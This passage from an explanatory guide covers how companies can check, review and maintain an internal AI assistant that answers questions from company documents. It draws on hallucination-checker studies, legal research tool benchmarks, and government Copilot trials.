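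A checker also needs to read enough of the source document. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that checks answers against documents of up to 32,000 tokens. On 337 examples averaging about 17,500 tokens, it caught 55% of the inserted errors, while a version limited to 8,000 tokens caught 6%. The full version's F1 score of 0.50 implies that fewer than half of its flags were right. It takes about 63 milliseconds to process 24,000 tokens, so a company could run it on every answer and send doubtful ones to a slower model.

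A checker's accuracy also depends on the kind of error. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested a checker on 4,086 examples based on US company filings. It was right 80.2% of the time, but it missed between 5.3% and 46.8% of errors, depending on their type. Surprisingly, it missed large departures from the right answer more often than small edits. An improved version reached 95.6%, but its instructions describe comparing the answer with the correct one as well as with the source. A checker in daily use has no correct answer to compare with, so 80.2% is the more useful figure.

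*K-FinHallu* (2026), a test on Korean financial documents, reports that even leading models had trouble judging whether the documents could answer the question. *DeepFact* (2026) compared checkers for long research reports. Checkers that looked at short snippets often rejected true claims because the support was spread across a document. General research agents found more of the support but also accepted passages that were only on the same topic as the claim. Searching more deeply raised one agent's cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim without improving its score.

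### What false alarms cost

Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers and 80 are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 10% of the right ones.

Errors caught = 80 × 0.8 = 64

False alarms = 920 × 0.1 = 92

Errors that pass = 80 − 64 = 16

The checker flags 156 answers, and only 41% of them are wrong. If each review takes six minutes, reviewing the flagged answers takes 15.6 hours, including 9.2 hours on correct answers. Reviewing all 1,000 answers would take 100 hours, so the checker lets the company find most of the errors in about a sixth of the time.

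The proportion of useful flags depends on how often the assistant is wrong. The table keeps the same checker and changes only the assistant.

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 |
| 80 | 64 | 92 | 41% | 16 |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |

As the assistant improves and makes fewer errors, reviewers see more false alarms for each real error. For the same reason, published figures look better than they would in use. In the legal test, for example, about a quarter of the citations contained an error, far more than a good assistant should produce.

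A checker that is rarely wrong about a single claim can still have a 10% false alarm rate. If an answer has ten correct claims and the checker has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it has a 9.6% chance of flagging the answer. Longer answers therefore raise more false alarms. Showing the reviewer the flagged claim beside the source passage shortens each review.

Reviewers who find that most flags are false may start to approve flagged answers without looking closely. If they approve a quarter of the 64 flagged errors, only 48 get corrected and 32 of the original 80 errors reach employees. Employees may also assume that an answer without a warning must be right. In the example, 16 of the 844 unflagged answers (1.9%) are wrong. That is much lower than the original error rate of 8%, but an employee who reads 50 unflagged answers would still see about one error.

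These figures assume that the checker can detect every kind of error, but comparing an answer with its cited sources can't reveal that the answer left out a contract. If 30 of the 80 wrong answers are incomplete lists and the checker catches 80% of the other 50, it finds 40 errors and misses the other 40.

### Matching review to the stakes

A review is worth its cost when:

chance of an error × harm from the error > cost of the review

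Because 41% of flagged answers are wrong, a review that costs €10 and always finds the error pays off when a mistake would cost more than about €24. For an unflagged answer, the threshold is about €530. The company spends €200,000 a year under Contract 1182, so accepting a 5% price rise when the cap is 3% would cost €4,000, which justifies a review even if the checker didn't flag the answer. A mistake about the canteen's opening hours would cost too little to justify a review, even if the answer were flagged.

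| Use | A serious error | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the travel policy | The answer comes from an old version | Automatic checks, with the policy's date beside the answer |
| Taking a figure for an internal report | The figure has the wrong unit or year | The report's writer opens the source of every figure |
| Replying to a supplier | The reply accepts a term the contract doesn't contain | A second person approves the reply before it goes out |
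| Reviewing contracts before a negotiation | The list omits a contract | Someone compares the list with the contract register and reads a sample of unlisted contracts |

The last case needs a different kind of review because reading the answer more carefully won't reveal what is missing. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) from Stanford University asked two commercial legal tools which US states let unemployed people qualify for benefits through an alternative period of past earnings. The official list had 38 states. Westlaw AI listed 49, including 37 of the 38, while Lexis+ AI listed 19, including 15 of the 38. A lawyer who checked the 49 entries on Westlaw's list could remove the wrong ones and would then be missing only one state. If she checked the 19 entries on the Lexis list, she would still be missing 23 states, and would have to check the states it left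 out to find them.

An incomplete list therefore takes more work to correct than one with some wrong entries. For a contract review, the company can set the assistant to include doubtful contracts and mark them as such. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) applies a similar idea to summaries of witness testimony by showing reviewers possible omissions as well as unsupported claims.

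### What the employee should see

For the supplier question, the assistant could put a short note above the list:

| Part of the note | Example |
|---|---|
| Sources searched | "I searched the contract archive and email, both updated this morning." |
| Sources unavailable | "The purchasing system did not respond. Four scanned contracts had no readable text." |
| Completeness | "I read 590 of the 612 contracts you can open, so this list may be incomplete." |

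Software should fill in these details from the search log. The warning also has to be specific. If every answer ends with "AI can make mistakes", employees can't tell this list from one the assistant checked against the full register.

A missing link is too subtle a warning that a citation has not been verified. LexisNexis told Law360 that a citation without a link in its tool is one the company could not validate (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). A label such as "source not verified" would be clearer to someone who doesn't know the convention.

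The employee may also need to know how broad the search was. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI 24 questions, both as part of a survey of all states and for up to three states at a time. Half the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83% with the narrower search. After a broad search, an assistant could offer to check the most important contracts individually.

### How often people open citations

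People seem to rarely open citations. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students use nine chatbots. They asked the students to judge whether the answers were accurate but did not mention the references. Students used references most with ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Average satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5.

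Web searchers click even less. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records from a panel of users and found that only 1% of visits to a page with a Google AI summary led to a click on a source cited in the summary. Many of those searches were probably casual, and the students had nothing at stake, so employees may check more often when they are responsible for the result.

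People don't always check AI answers, though, even when they are professionally responsible for the work. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which a person who wrote court filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker can't show how often AI answers are wrong, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many errors went unnoticed. Vendors' incident counts have the same problem and are most useful for finding individual cases to study.

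The students hovered over citations more often than they clicked them, so an assistant should show the quoted passage and the document's date and status when an employee hovers over a citation. For high-stakes answers, it can place the passages next to the claims so that employees can check them without an extra step.

### Government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) covers the UK ministry's trial from October to December 2024. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff. It asked licence holders to keep a diary of their use for a week and received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%.

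Of those 300 people, 72% were satisfied with Copilot. When asked whether they had seen false or misleading information presented as fact, 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% were unsure. Most of the rest didn't answer. The 22% is a share of people, not of answers, and it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Some interviewees said they might not review an output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it.

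The trial provides little evidence about searching company documents, because only 57 of the 1,424 recorded tasks involved looking for existing information. Based on users' estimates, Copilot saved an average of 0.7 hours per search task, after the department adjusted for unused answers and for tasks users would not otherwise have done. The department found no robust evidence that time savings raised productivity, though it had collected little data on this.

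It also observed 11 people doing set tasks. Copilot users summarised two reports in under 13 minutes, while people without it took almost 42. The Copilot users also scored higher for accuracy, with 4 out of 5 against 2.5. In spreadsheet analysis they were slower and less accurate, scoring 1.5 against 2.7. With only two or three people in each group, these differences could easily come from the participants' own skills, but they are a reason to test each kind of task separately.

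In an Australian government trial, checking also used up some of the time saved. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*, participants had to verify and edit Copilot's outputs, and up to 7% said Copilot added time to activities. In a survey, 61% of managers could not confidently identify which work came from Copilot. These managers are unlikely to know which documents need closer review, so employees should mark work that relies on the assistant.

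### Evidence from legal research tools

Legal research offers some of the best independent evidence because lawyers can check an answer against published law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) wrote down their test plan in advance and asked commercial tools more than 200 questions. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. LexisNexis replied that its own data suggested a much lower rate.

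Those figures are now dated. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* argues that the tools have improved so much that nobody should use the study against them in 2026. It also found that most of the vendors it examined had made excessive claims and later softened them. LexisNexis, for instance, changed "hallucination-free" to "trustworthy" in the title of a blog post.

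Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) compared ChatGPT and three legal products with lawyers on 200 research questions. The four products scored within four points of each other and did at least as well as the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But none of the market leaders took part, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes.

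Afane and colleagues did test the market leaders, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment law. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering yes to everything would have scored 50%. Westlaw limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut much of the explanation. The task was also harder than ordinary research because it required a correct answer for every state. This test is the more relevant of the two for a company that wants complete lists of contracts.

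The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83%. They checked the 181 provisions it had apparently listed by mistake and found that 135 were real laws missing from the government's list. Correcting for this raised its score to 92%. They did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so 92% isn't directly comparable with 58% and 64%. The government's list had these gaps even though lawyers had spent more than six months compiling it, which is a reason to let reviewers challenge a company's contract register as well as the assistant.

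### Learning from user reports

A "thumbs down" shows that a user was unhappy, but not what was wrong. *Iterate Until Retrieved* (2026) examined 5,000 pieces of feedback from two support assistants in daily use. Only 42.3% of the feedback on one assistant and 21.5% on the other contained enough information to write a factual correction. A better feedback form would have fields for what was wrong, the right answer and the document that supports it. It should also automatically save the question, the retrieved chunks and the model version.

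After adding a correction to the collection, someone should ask the original question again. Customers of the support assistants typically had about 450,000 documents each, so a new note could easily rank too low to be passed to the model. If the search misses the note, rewording it to match how people ask may help.

Employees rarely report omissions, because someone who is shown nine contracts has no reason to suspect that a tenth is missing. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the answers nobody flagged. At the 1.9% error rate in the earlier example, a sample of 100 would contain about two errors, but there is a 15% chance that it would contain none, so one sample without errors is weak evidence that the assistant is working well.

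Each report then has to reach someone who can fix the cause. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Argonne National Laboratory does this for an assistant that helps people use its supercomputers. For each failure, software checks whether the retrieved passages were sufficient and whether the answer was anywhere in the collection.

| Retrieved passages sufficient? | Answer in the collection? | Who should act |
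|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The people responsible for the model and its instructions |
| No | Yes | The people responsible for search |
| No | No | The owner of the documents |

The software also checks for broken tools and services first. Across 2,174 exchanges with users, the share of failures that it could not assign to anyone fell from 41.4% to 14.2% as the team improved the software. It agreed with experts on 123 of 150 cases, up from 108, so people still need to check some assignments. The laboratory had not yet put any approved document change into the live index, so the study does not show that users got better answers.

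### Repeating test questions

A fixed set of test questions can reveal problems that users don't report. Some questions should have stable answers, and others should ask about things the documents deliberately leave out. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls the second kind canaries. Systems were not supposed to answer them, but the share they answered ranged from 0% to 98%. On ordinary questions, about 2% of answers were wrong even though the system had returned sources.

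A small daily test can miss a fault that affects few questions. If a fault affects 2% of questions, a test set of 50 questions has a 64% chance of including at least one affected question, and a set of 200 has a 98% chance. A company can run a short set every day to catch large failures and the full set every week.

The company should also run the full set of test questions before releasing any change to the model, instructions, parser or index. Changing one component at a time makes a drop in the score easier to explain. Keeping the old index until the new one passes lets the company switch back quickly. The vendor of a bought assistant may change its model without notice, and the daily questions can also help detect this.

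The tests have to include errors that matter in the company's work. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) describes customer support answers that counted as successful under standard scoring even though they misread an error code or gave troubleshooting steps in the wrong order. For contracts, one test could check whether the assistant still chooses Amendment 2 over the original.

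Simple counts from daily use can give an earlier warning. If the share of declined questions doubles overnight, a connector may have lost access to its source. If citations to one folder stop completely, someone may have moved it.

### Giving documents an owner

Many wrong answers come from outdated documents, and changing the model won't fix those answers. Every important folder needs an owner who can confirm that a document is current, replace it, mark it as superseded or withdraw it. Assigning ownership to a role, such as head of purchasing, is safer than assigning it to a named person, who may leave.

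Nobody can regularly review 40,000 documents, so the company can start with the ones the assistant cites most. It can review a document sooner when a user disputes it, its review date passes or another document contradicts it. Software or a language model can propose the correction, but the document's owner should approve it. At Argonne, Jiang and colleagues require the owners' approval for every change to the documents.

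The owner also needs a deadline. If nobody confirms a travel policy by its review date, the assistant can keep using it but add "last confirmed in March 2024" to the answer. A price list may need a stricter rule that removes it from ordinary searches until someone confirms the prices.
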